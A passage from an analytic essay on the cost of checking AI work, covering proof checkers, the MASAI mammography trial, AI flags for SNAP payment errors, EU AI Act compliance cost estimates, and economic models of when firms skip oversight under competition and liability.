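Lu and colleagues call the difference between this and $s$ the *verifier gain*. If an AI checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the worker is right half the time, 75% of accepted answers are right. If the problem is hard and the worker is right only 5% of the time, the figure drops to 14%, because far more of the answers being checked are wrong. For a proof checker, $f$ is zero, so an accepted proof is valid even after thousands of failed attempts. The firm pays for the computing, but nobody has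 to read the failures.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on mathematical and logical problems, even when AI models did the checking. Some of those problems are much easier to check than to solve. Solving a hard Sudoku takes a lot of work, but anyone can confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Factual questions don't have this advantage, because the checker needs to know the same fact as the worker.

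A mathematician still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. The proof checker establishes that the statement follows from the axioms, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a familiar conjecture but is much easier to prove. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can also pass the checker, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The reader should also check that the proof adds no axioms and leaves no gaps, though software can list these. All this may take an hour for a proof that would take months to read, or much longer if the theorem rests on many new definitions. The mathematician also has to judge whether the result is interesting, because no program can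 determine that.

Similar tools can prove that a computer program meets a formal specification, but they too miss errors that the specification doesn't cover. The faulty billing function in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would have passed against a specification that omitted refunds. Automatic tests are even weaker, because they cover only the examples somebody thought of.

Most office work has no formal specification, but a program can check parts of it. Ahuja's study used one to test whether each quoted passage appeared in the filing that the AI cited. In the two tasks based on real filings, 93% and 92% of the passages did. The program can find the rest at almost no cost. A similar lookup would have shown that the cases in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion didn't exist. But a genuine passage may not support the claim, and checking that takes a reader who understands both.

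### Reading mammograms with fewer radiologists

The best evidence that AI can make review cheaper without missing more errors comes from breast cancer screening. Even without AI, two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need both readers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists could also use the AI's results while reading.

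*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with no significant rise in false alarms. If every reading takes equally long, a 44% cut means that about one scan in eight still had two readers. The saving could not have exceeded 50%, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

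Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening missed fewer, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The panel thinks most of the increase was a real benefit, because the additional tumors were mostly small but invasive. *Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are a better measure of missed errors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reported 12% fewer of them in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

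The size of the gain in detection is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, notes that the trial's three published analyses cover different populations and outcomes. The first, with 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even if AI had added no detections, the hospitals would still have saved reading time without missing more cancers.

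This worked partly because the AI's scores were a good guide to which scans had cancer. On Norwegian data, the version used in the trial gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening found. By comparison, Sonnet 5's least confident 30% of audits contained just over half of its errors. But the AI gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers, which is a good reason to keep one radiologist on every scan.

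A firm can copy this design only if it already pays for two checks. If one person reviews each contract today, there is no second reader to remove, and removing the only one would be a much riskier step that the trial didn't test. The evidence was also expensive and slow to gather, because the trial needed more than 100,000 women and up to two years for the interval cancers to appear. A national screening programme can spread that cost over millions of scans. Strictly, the evidence applies only to the version of the AI tested. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian data, which is probably an improvement, but nobody will repeat the whole trial for every update.

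### Finding errors in food-benefit payments

AI can also lower the cost of review by directing reviewers to the cases most likely to contain errors. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, state caseworkers decide how much each household gets and sometimes make mistakes. From October 2027, states where wrong payments make up 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Experienced staff can check cases before a state pays, but there aren't enough of them to check every case.

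*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal records of past errors to simulate several ways of choosing what to check. In risk-based review, a statistical model picks the cases most likely to contain an error, and a reviewer searches chosen parts of each, such as earned income. With AI flags, a language model reads every case file and points to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. In the combined method, the reviewer checks flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then searches the riskiest unflagged cases.

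In 27 jurisdictions, the error rate started at 6% or more. The combined method brought it below the threshold in 26 of them, risk-based review in 25, and AI flags alone in 19. Where both the combined method and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

No real AI system took part in the simulation, and the large ratio follows mostly from the assumptions:

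| Assumption | Ordinary check | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 10 minutes for each part of a case | 5 minutes |
| Chance that the reviewer fixes an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Share of checks with an error to find | Depends on the case | 80% |

With AI flags, a reviewer spends 5 minutes per check and fixes an error in 64% of checks, which works out to about 8 minutes per error fixed. Ordinary checks would take 20 minutes per error fixed even if every check had an error to find, and 80 minutes if only a quarter did. So AI flags were bound to look much faster before the simulation used any data.

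The assumed time for ordinary checks looks too long. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check both earned and unearned income, which the simulation would count as two checks taking 20 minutes. At two and a half minutes per check, the 80-minute figure falls to 20, and the advantage of AI flags shrinks to a factor of two or three. Chohlas-Wood also tried faster reviews and many other variations, and in every one the combined method stayed cheaper than risk-based review in most of the jurisdictions where both worked. The finding that AI flags help is therefore more believable than the factor of seven, provided a real AI system can find most visible errors without too many false flags.

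An AI system that reads a case file can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, checking AI flags alone could not uncover enough errors for the state to reach the target. In the District of Columbia, even the combined method fell just short, partly because reviewers in the simulation never searched a flagged case for other errors. Real reviewers might do the same, since a flag draws attention to one problem and away from the rest of the file.

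The cost figures leave out building the system, connecting it to state records and correcting the errors found. They also leave out the burden on applicants, who may wait longer or have to send more documents when a flag is wrong.

In both SNAP and mammography, AI helps people check work that people would have done and checked anyway. Caseworkers' typing mistakes have little to do with a language model's blind spots, which makes this different from checking AI's own output. If AI also made the first decision about a household's benefits, it would probably miss more of the errors when checking, for the reasons Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

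### What makes a task cheap to oversee

Oversight is cheap when software can check the work by itself, as it can with a formal proof or the wording of a quotation. When a person has to judge, oversight costs less if each claim comes with short evidence, so that confirming an answer takes much less work than finding it. Reviewing only some of the work saves money mainly by letting errors through, unless the errors are concentrated in cases the firm can recognise in advance. Finding out where the errors are takes hundreds of cases with known answers, and this fixed cost is easier to recover over a large volume of similar work.

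Tasks are slow to oversee if their worst errors are omissions, because nothing on the page shows the checker what is missing. The analyst's one-page brief contains both wrong figures and omissions. Suppose the analyst spends 20 of the 28 minutes of checking on finding the brief's figures in the filings. If each figure linked to the right line, that might take five minutes, which would cut the whole check to 13 minutes and raise the net saving on the brief from 56 minutes to 71. But if one of the companies had corrected its accounts in a later filing that the AI never opened, the brief would be wrong even though every link worked. The analyst would have to know the company well enough to look for the correction, and links wouldn't make that any quicker.

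## What do audits, records and legal duties add to the bill?

Links to sources make each brief quicker to check, but a firm may also have to pay for a risk assessment before it starts, records of what the system did, trained staff and a yearly audit. These costs are mostly fixed, so they change little with the number of briefs. The best-documented case is the European Union's AI Act, although its most expensive rules don't apply yet.

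### What the AI Act requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. Others stand alone and are used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Only certain uses within these areas count as high-risk, such as grading students. An analyst's brief on company filings normally would not.

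The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (its developer) to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and make the system accurate and secure. The provider also needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Before selling the system, it has to complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the rules.

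The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve every output, so the deployer still has to decide how much human review to pay for.

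Most stand-alone systems don't need an outside auditor. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone type that an outside body may have to assess. Providers of other stand-alone systems do their own assessments. *The European Union's AI Act*, a legal critique, objects that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. Self-assessment is cheaper, but if the critics are right, some of it will be oversight in name only.

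The amendment delayed the rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The technical standards that tell firms how to comply were late, and lawmakers thought keeping the old date could raise costs significantly. A provider that puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. This saves money, but it could discourage providers from improving old systems.

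The amendment softened the duty to train staff, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Firms must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### What the Commission's study expected

Since the high-risk rules don't apply yet, the cost figures for them are forecasts. The most detailed come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission paid for. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the time for each task from standard tables, and priced most of it at €32 an hour. Then they added the cost of extra staff, software and security tests. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they arrived at these yearly figures:

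| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. The figure for human oversight covers a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400), €500 of software and 27 hours of other staff work. If a full-time year is 1,700 hours, a tenth of that allows about 360 checks of 28 minutes each, or fewer than two per working day. A bank that used AI to assess thousands of loan applications would need far more time to review them all. The estimate is therefore closer to the cost of monitoring a system than to the cost of reviewing its decisions. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know what kind of oversight regulators would accept.

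Renda and colleagues estimated that leaving out the work firms already do without being legally required to would reduce the yearly cost to €18,629 by 2025. But they had no data on what firms were doing, so they assumed that the best-prepared industry could avoid half of the cost and that other industries would gradually catch up according to how heavily they used data.

The quality management system is more expensive. A firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and take one product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A firm that only needs to upgrade its system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at the start and the same yearly amount.

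Renda and colleagues also give a formula for smaller firms. It treats about half of the set-up cost as the same for every firm and lets the other half rise with the number of employees. The yearly €71,400 doesn't change with size. For a firm that starts without a quality system and sells one product, the formula gives these first-year costs:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
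| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The pattern is plausible, but it comes from one expert's figures for a firm of 100 people and an assumption about which costs are fixed. The study also excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms are more likely to need, and the income a firm loses while it waits for approval.

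### The dispute over €31 billion

A few months later, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, describe as a high-profile US lobbyist.

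The €31 billion is about 17% of €182 billion, the total AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 under the higher of the study's two forecasts. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total. Mueller had also ignored the work that firms would do anyway. With both corrections, the study's figures for the same five years add up to about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments.

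CEPS is right about this. The share of high-risk systems is uncertain, but the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. Even 15% would bring the total to less than a quarter of €31 billion.

Mueller's other figure is better supported. The press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost for a typical small or mid-sized firm that deploys a high-risk system at up to €400,000. The study gives €401,450 as the most that a firm of 100 people would pay in its first year. CEPS suspected that Mueller had simply added the highest set-up cost to the yearly cost, but the study adds them too. Mueller was wrong to apply the figure to firms that deploy AI, because only providers need a quality management system.

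The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of the quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought counting it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. That may be true of large manufacturers, but Renda and colleagues found that small firms are less likely to have one. Leaving it out therefore hides the cost for small firms, where it matters most.

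### What later figures add

Newer estimates are less detailed. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. This is also the top of the range that Renda and colleagues gave for the whole world in 2025. If the estimate comes from their study, it is too high for Europe alone. The study's highest figure for Europe was €0.7 billion, or €1.5 billion with conformity assessments.

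The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims that simplifying digital rules could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers rules on data and cybersecurity as well as AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and points out that other effects of the changes could outweigh the savings.

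In a 2019 survey of small businesses that Renda and colleagues cite, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 18% had spent more. These amounts are much smaller than the forecasts for a provider of high-risk AI. But the GDPR applies to almost every business, including many that only keep a customer list, so its costs are a better guide to what an ordinary user of AI might pay.

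### What happened under Sarbanes-Oxley

American accounting law gives a better idea of how such costs develop. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires listed companies to assess their *internal controls*, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to test the controls.

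The burden was heaviest for small companies. In 2006 the GAO reported on companies that had complied with the new rules in 2004. Those with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. The fees cover the whole audit, which probably already cost small companies more relative to their revenue, so the new rules account for only part of the gap.

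Costs fell once auditors had clearer instructions. In 2007 regulators allowed them to concentrate on the controls where a failure would do the most damage. A 2009 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, found that the average yearly cost for companies with the outside audit fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the change. The AI Act's costs may also fall once standards exist, but a 19% fall wouldn't make much difference to a small firm.

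The evidence on benefits is mixed. In a 2010 article in the Journal of Finance, Peter Iliev compared small companies just above and below the size at which the rules applied. Compliance made companies report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it lowered their market value. In 2017, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies had saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that some had lost $719 million in operating performance because they failed to report weak controls and didn't fix them. On this estimate, the audits would have been worth their cost for exempt companies as a group, although most had no serious weakness to find and would only have paid the fee.

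Some companies changed their behavior to avoid the duty. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies with a reason to stay below the threshold invested less and paid more cash out to shareholders. AI developers may do something similar, since some told Renda and colleagues in interviews that they might avoid the extra cost by not building any regulated AI systems. The total cost of compliance would then look low partly because firms had given up useful products.

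### How many tasks pay for a fixed cost?

Whether a firm can afford fixed oversight depends on how much each task saves after review. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional work, provide realistic prices. On average, an expert's time for one of their tasks cost $361, and reviewing an AI version cost $86. The AI itself cost less than a dollar, which the sums here ignore. If the reviewer rejects the AI's work, the expert does the task by hand. With an acceptance rate of $a$, the average saving per task is therefore

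$$361a - 86$$

At an acceptance rate of 80%, this is about $200. A firm that spends $200,000 a year on audits, records and training needs about 1,000 tasks a year to break even. With 500 tasks it loses $100,000, even though every task looks profitable to the people doing it. The table gives the number of tasks needed for other combinations:

| Acceptance rate | Saving per task | $50,000 fixed cost | $200,000 fixed cost | $1 million fixed cost |
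|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $58 | 860 | 3,400 | 17,000 |
| 60% | $131 | 380 | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| 80% | $203 | 250 | 990 | 4,900 |
| 95% | $257 | 190 | 780 | 3,900 |

Improving the AI helps most when it is still poor. Going from 40% to 60% more than halves the number of tasks, while going from 80% to 95% cuts it by only about a fifth. By then, most of the cost per task is the $86 for review, which the firm pays whether or not it accepts the work. Halving the fixed cost halves the number of tasks however good the AI is.

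Each of these tasks takes an expert nearly seven hours by hand, so a thousand of them would keep about four people busy full-time for a year. A firm in which only two people do this kind of work can't reach the break-even point unless AI makes it worthwhile to take on more of it.

The averages also make AI look better than it would on a typical task, because a few large tasks pull them up. The median task was worth $175, less than half the mean. If review costs fall in proportion, such a task saves about $98 at an acceptance rate of 80%, and the firm needs about 2,000 of them. But Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages, and their experts were unusually experienced, so the savings per task may be larger.

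Some fixed spending partly pays for itself by making review cheaper, as citations and stated confidence did in Ahuja's tests. If better records halved the $86 review cost, each task would save about $246, and the firm would need about 810 tasks to break even instead of 990. A record-keeping system would be worth buying only if it cost less than $43 per task. Ahuja's tests don't show whether it would, because they leave out the cost of recording who approved what and of checking that a tool still behaves the same after a model update.

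### Small firms and rare uses

Large firms can run into this problem too. A company with twenty AI products can spread the cost of its quality management system across them, but the €29,277 in the Commission's study applies to each system. Suppose a large company builds twenty high-risk systems for its own use, and each handles 100 tasks a year. If a euro counts as a dollar, compliance costs $293 per task and the saving after review is $203, so the company loses money on every system. Each system would need to handle about 144 tasks a year to break even, or 92 with the lower estimate of €18,629.

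This rules out some uses of AI that work well. A model that helped choose among candidates for senior posts might be accurate and easy to review, but a company that fills ten such posts a year has very little time to save. The company could still want the model because it led to better choices, and the compliance cost would then be part of what it paid for them.

Most small firms will buy high-risk systems instead of building them, and the developer can then spread the cost across its customers. If a developer with 100 employees pays €264,000 to €401,000 in its first year and has 500 customers, each customer's share is about €530 to €800. With five customers, it is €53,000 to €80,000. So a small firm can probably afford a system that many others also use, such as one for sorting job applications. But there may be no system for sale for an unusual task, because too few firms would buy it to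 cover the cost of the paperwork.

A firm that buys an AI system still has duties of its own as the deployer. Even a small firm has to train someone to oversee the system and have that person present whenever it is in use. If the training takes two days and the firm uses the system twice a month, it may never recover the time. Outsiders could do some of this work for several firms at once. Representatives of small firms told Renda and colleagues that they wanted shared platforms for testing and legal advice, which would turn part of a fixed cost into a fee for each use.

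The 2026 amendment is meant to lower the fixed cost. The European Union now lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for technical documentation. All small and medium-sized firms can also use a simpler way to set up a quality management system, which was previously open only to the smallest firms. The effort that goes into the quality system should also be in proportion to the firm's size. This could matter more than the simplified form, because €62,400 of the yearly €71,400 in the Commission's study is for overseeing the quality system, and the study used the same figure for a firm of ten people as for a firm of a hundred. However, small providers must still keep the same rigour and level of protection, so how much they save will depend on whether regulators accept a system that one person can run part-time.

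## When does a firm gain by leaving AI unchecked?

A firm that has met its legal duties still has to decide how much of its AI work to check. If it counts only its own costs, it will skip some checks that are worth paying for, because other people bear part of the damage from a missed error. Competition often makes this worse, but under some conditions it makes firms more careful.

### One firm's decision

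Suppose a check costs $k$. The AI's work contains an error with probability $p$, the check catches a share $q$ of errors, and each escaped error causes a total loss of $L$. The firm bears a share $\phi$ of that loss through repairs, compensation and lost customers. The check prevents an average loss of $pqL$, but only $\phi pqL$ of this would have fallen on the firm. Skipping the check therefore pays for the firm and harms society as a whole when

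$$\phi\,p\,q\,L < k < p\,q\,L$$

Economists call the part of the loss that falls on people outside the firm an *externality*. If the check costs more than the average loss it prevents, $pqL$, skipping it is right for society as a whole. For example, paying $28 to prevent an average loss of $20 wastes $8.

At $60 an hour, Lijo's one-page brief costs $90 without AI, $34 with AI and a check, and $6 with AI and no check. Suppose one unchecked AI brief in ten contains an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and briefs written without AI have errors as often as checked AI briefs. Each uncaught error costs $2,000, of which the firm pays $200.

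| Method | Cost of the work | Briefs with an error | Total cost to the firm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $90 | 2% | $94 | $130 |
| AI, checked | $34 | 2% | $38 | $74 |
| AI, unchecked | $6 | 10% | $26 | $206 |

The firm saves $12 a brief by not checking the AI's work, but everyone else loses $144. Unchecked AI is therefore the cheapest method for the firm and the most expensive for society. Banning AI would be a poor solution, because handwritten briefs cost society $56 more each than checked AI briefs. Making the firm bear more than 17.5% of the losses would be enough to make checking worthwhile for it, because a check costs $28 and prevents an average of $160 in losses.

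Firms can also save money by not reviewing work that staff write without AI. Skipping review is more tempting with AI because review makes up most of the cost. Dropping a 28-minute review cuts the total time for a brief by about a quarter if staff write it without AI, but by more than four fifths if AI writes it.

### A model in which checking falls behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task $i$ two costs:

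$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K_C} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

The cost to automate, $c_A$, falls as computing power $K_C$ grows. The cost to verify, $c_H$, is the cost of having a person confirm the result. It rises with the expert's wage $w$ and with the feedback delay $t_{fb}$, the time before anyone can see how the work turned out. The delay may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. The cost to verify falls as people's accumulated experience, $S_{nm}$, grows.

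A firm automates a task if $c_A$ is below the wage, and can afford to check it if $c_H$ is below a budget $B$. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI is more expensive than a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but it doesn't make them affordable to check. Suppose AI is cheaper than a person for 40 tasks out of 100, and people can afford to check 30 of those. The other 10 are in the Runaway Risk Zone. If doubling computing power makes AI cheaper for 80 tasks, and people can afford to check only 40 of them, the zone grows from 10 tasks to 40.

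Automation may also make checking more expensive. In the model, people gain experience from routine work ($T_m$) and simulated practice ($T_{sim}$), and lose it at a rate $d$:

$$\dot S_{nm} = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S_{nm}$$

In the long run, experience settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". As evidence that it has begun, they cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations.

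Their argument that skipping checks is "privately rational" comes from the firm's choice of budget. The firm picks $B$ to minimise

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v(B))\,L_a$$

Here $C(B)$ is spending on checks, $L_a$ is the amount of AI work, $s_v$ is the share of it that people can reliably verify, and $\tau$ is the AI's alignment, or the degree to which it does what people intended. The firm pays a price $\ell$ for each unit of unverified work that goes wrong, so $\ell$ plays the same role as $\phi L$ in the brief example. When $\ell$ is close to zero, the firm saves money by cutting checks to the minimum. The firm also spends less on checks if the AI is better aligned, and more if the firm uses more AI.

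Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty work can pass every automated test and look valuable until the damage appears. One of their examples is a program that works as intended but contains a hidden security flaw.

### How far to trust the model

The model's central assumption, that verification stays limited by human time, is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution, and no longer as verification, once software can measure whether something is right, as when a program passes a test. Verification then includes only the checks that people still have to do, so we can't conclude from the model that checking as a whole will stay expensive. That depends on how much of it software can take over. In formal mathematics, proof checkers already do most of the checking.

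Firms could also have AI do the checks that still need judgement. In the model this makes checking almost free, but a "correlation penalty", which stands for errors the two systems share, multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from what people want. The penalty is much greater than 1 by assumption. AI systems do share many errors, but if the penalty were modest, AI checks could still be well worth having.

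The formula's treatment of feedback delay is also questionable. Checking work costs ten times as much under the formula if the outcome appears after ten years rather than one. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the outcome appears. That makes sense for someone who guarantees an investment, but an analyst can compare a brief with the filings in 28 minutes, no matter how long the client would have taken to notice an error.

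The argument about experience has two weaknesses. In the model, people gain no experience from reviewing AI work, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got better at finding defects once they saw their results. In another version of the model, experts' wages rise faster than their speed. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much costs 50% more per check. Losing experience then makes checking cheaper, the opposite of the Missing Junior Loop.

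The zones also consider the cost of using AI and the cost of checking its work separately, without adding them. Suppose a task costs $90 by hand, $6 with AI and $88 to check, and the firm is willing to spend $100 on the check. The task falls in the Safe Industrial Zone, but doing it with AI and checking the result costs $94, which is $4 more than doing it by hand. Oversight may therefore cancel the entire gain from AI on some tasks in the "safe" zone.

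Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model to data. They take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and their graphs are only illustrations. The model gives good reason to expect unchecked AI to spread wherever firms pay little for errors, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the economy that is.

### What rivals change

A firm that skips checks can work faster or charge less, and so take customers from a rival that does check. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models this as a game. In each round, two firms split a market worth $b$ in proportion to their speed. Working safely costs $c$, and a firm that works unsafely is $s$ times as fast.

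| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | $b/2 - c$ | $b/(s+1) - c$ |
| Firm is unsafe | $sb/(s+1)$ | $b/2$ |

Suppose two firms compete in a market worth 100, safety costs each firm 10, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If both firms are safe, they earn 40 each. If one stops checking, it earns 60 and the safe one earns 30. If both stop, they earn 50 each.

Now suppose that accidents from unchecked work also cost a firm 15 on average. A firm without rivals would pay for checks, because they cost only 10. But a firm with a rival earns more by skipping them, whether the rival checks its work (45 instead of 40) or not (35 instead of 30). So both firms skip the checks and earn 35 each, although they would earn 40 each if both checked.

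The difference comes from the customers a firm wins, or avoids losing, by skipping checks. They are worth 10 in this example. If $g$ is the profit on those customers, a firm skips the check when

$$k + g > \phi\,p\,q\,L$$

The size of $g$ depends on how much speed or price a firm gives up by being careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. If safety reduces performance only slightly, they stay safe even when their rivals are close behind. If it reduces performance a lot, which is more likely according to the paper, subsidies that help weaker developers catch up lead all developers to compromise on safety.

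People seem to react to this pressure in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A preference for risk alone could not explain this. But this was an idealised game, and a real company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider.

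A disaster may also harm the firms that lose the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues that accounts for this harm and for how much each firm minds a rival winning. A firm that would be equally happy with a rival's safe success has no reason to cut safety. A firm that cares only about winning does have a reason, and its cuts give competitors a reason to cut safety too.

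### When buyers pay for reliability

A careless firm's lower prices don't force its rivals to stop checking if buyers would rather pay for checked work. Suppose $1,000 of the $2,000 loss from a faulty brief falls on the client. A check lowers the chance of an error by eight percentage points, so it is worth $80 to the client. The careful firm needs to charge only $12 more than the careless one to earn the same profit, and a client who can tell which firm checks its work will pay that.

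A client who can't tell a checked brief from an unchecked one will choose the cheaper. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect cheap, unaudited work to crowd out careful work. They suggest secure records of who approved an output and which tools produced it, and expect buyers to pay extra for work that has them. Such records would help, but a reviewer can sign a brief without reading it.

Even a well-informed client won't pay to have an AI's work checked if somebody else bears the loss from its mistakes. An employer that uses AI to reject job applications may never learn that it rejected a good candidate unfairly, and the candidate has no say in which system the employer buys.

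The chance of exposure can also change a firm's calculation. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds to the race game a probability that customers find out about unsafe work and stop using the product. With the numbers above and no accident costs, an unsafe firm facing a safe rival earns 60 if customers don't find out and nothing if they do. At a one-in-three chance of exposure, it earns 40 on average, the same as a safe firm. If exposure is more likely than that, being safe earns more. The threat of exposure probably helps most with products that customers use often and can judge for themselves.

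Competition can even make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that rent the same AI model and compete for customers. Each firm faces fines and reputational damage from its own accidents, and can reduce the number of accidents by buying extra safety training. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so a safer firm can expand and take business from its rivals. The firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because part of each firm's gain comes from its rivals' losses.

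This is compatible with the race game, despite appearances, because competition rewards a firm for lowering its own costs. A firm will compete on safety if it bears the cost of accidents, but by skipping checks if other people bear it. Tsoy covers only everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

In the same model, the company that supplies the AI may invest too little in safety because it can recover in fees only part of what its customers gain from safer AI. A firm that uses the AI may therefore have to pay for checks to catch errors that its supplier had too little reason to prevent.

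### Making firms pay for the damage

Legal liability raises $\phi$, the share of the loss that the firm bears. In the brief example, raising it from 10% to 20% would make checking worthwhile for a firm without competitors, because the firm would then spend $28 to avoid an expected $32 of losses.

This works only if victims know what happened to them. If one victim in ten traces the loss to the brief and recovers all of it, the firm bears 10% of the losses on average. Courts could award ten times the damage to make up for the other nine, but they would have to know how many cases go undetected, and no multiplier would work for harm that nobody ever traces.

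Liability also has to fall on someone who can prevent the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if several parties could each reduce the harm, any that escape liability will do too little to reduce it. It objects that the person who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Holding reviewers responsible won't fix a faulty system they can't inspect, even if doing so looks like strong oversight.

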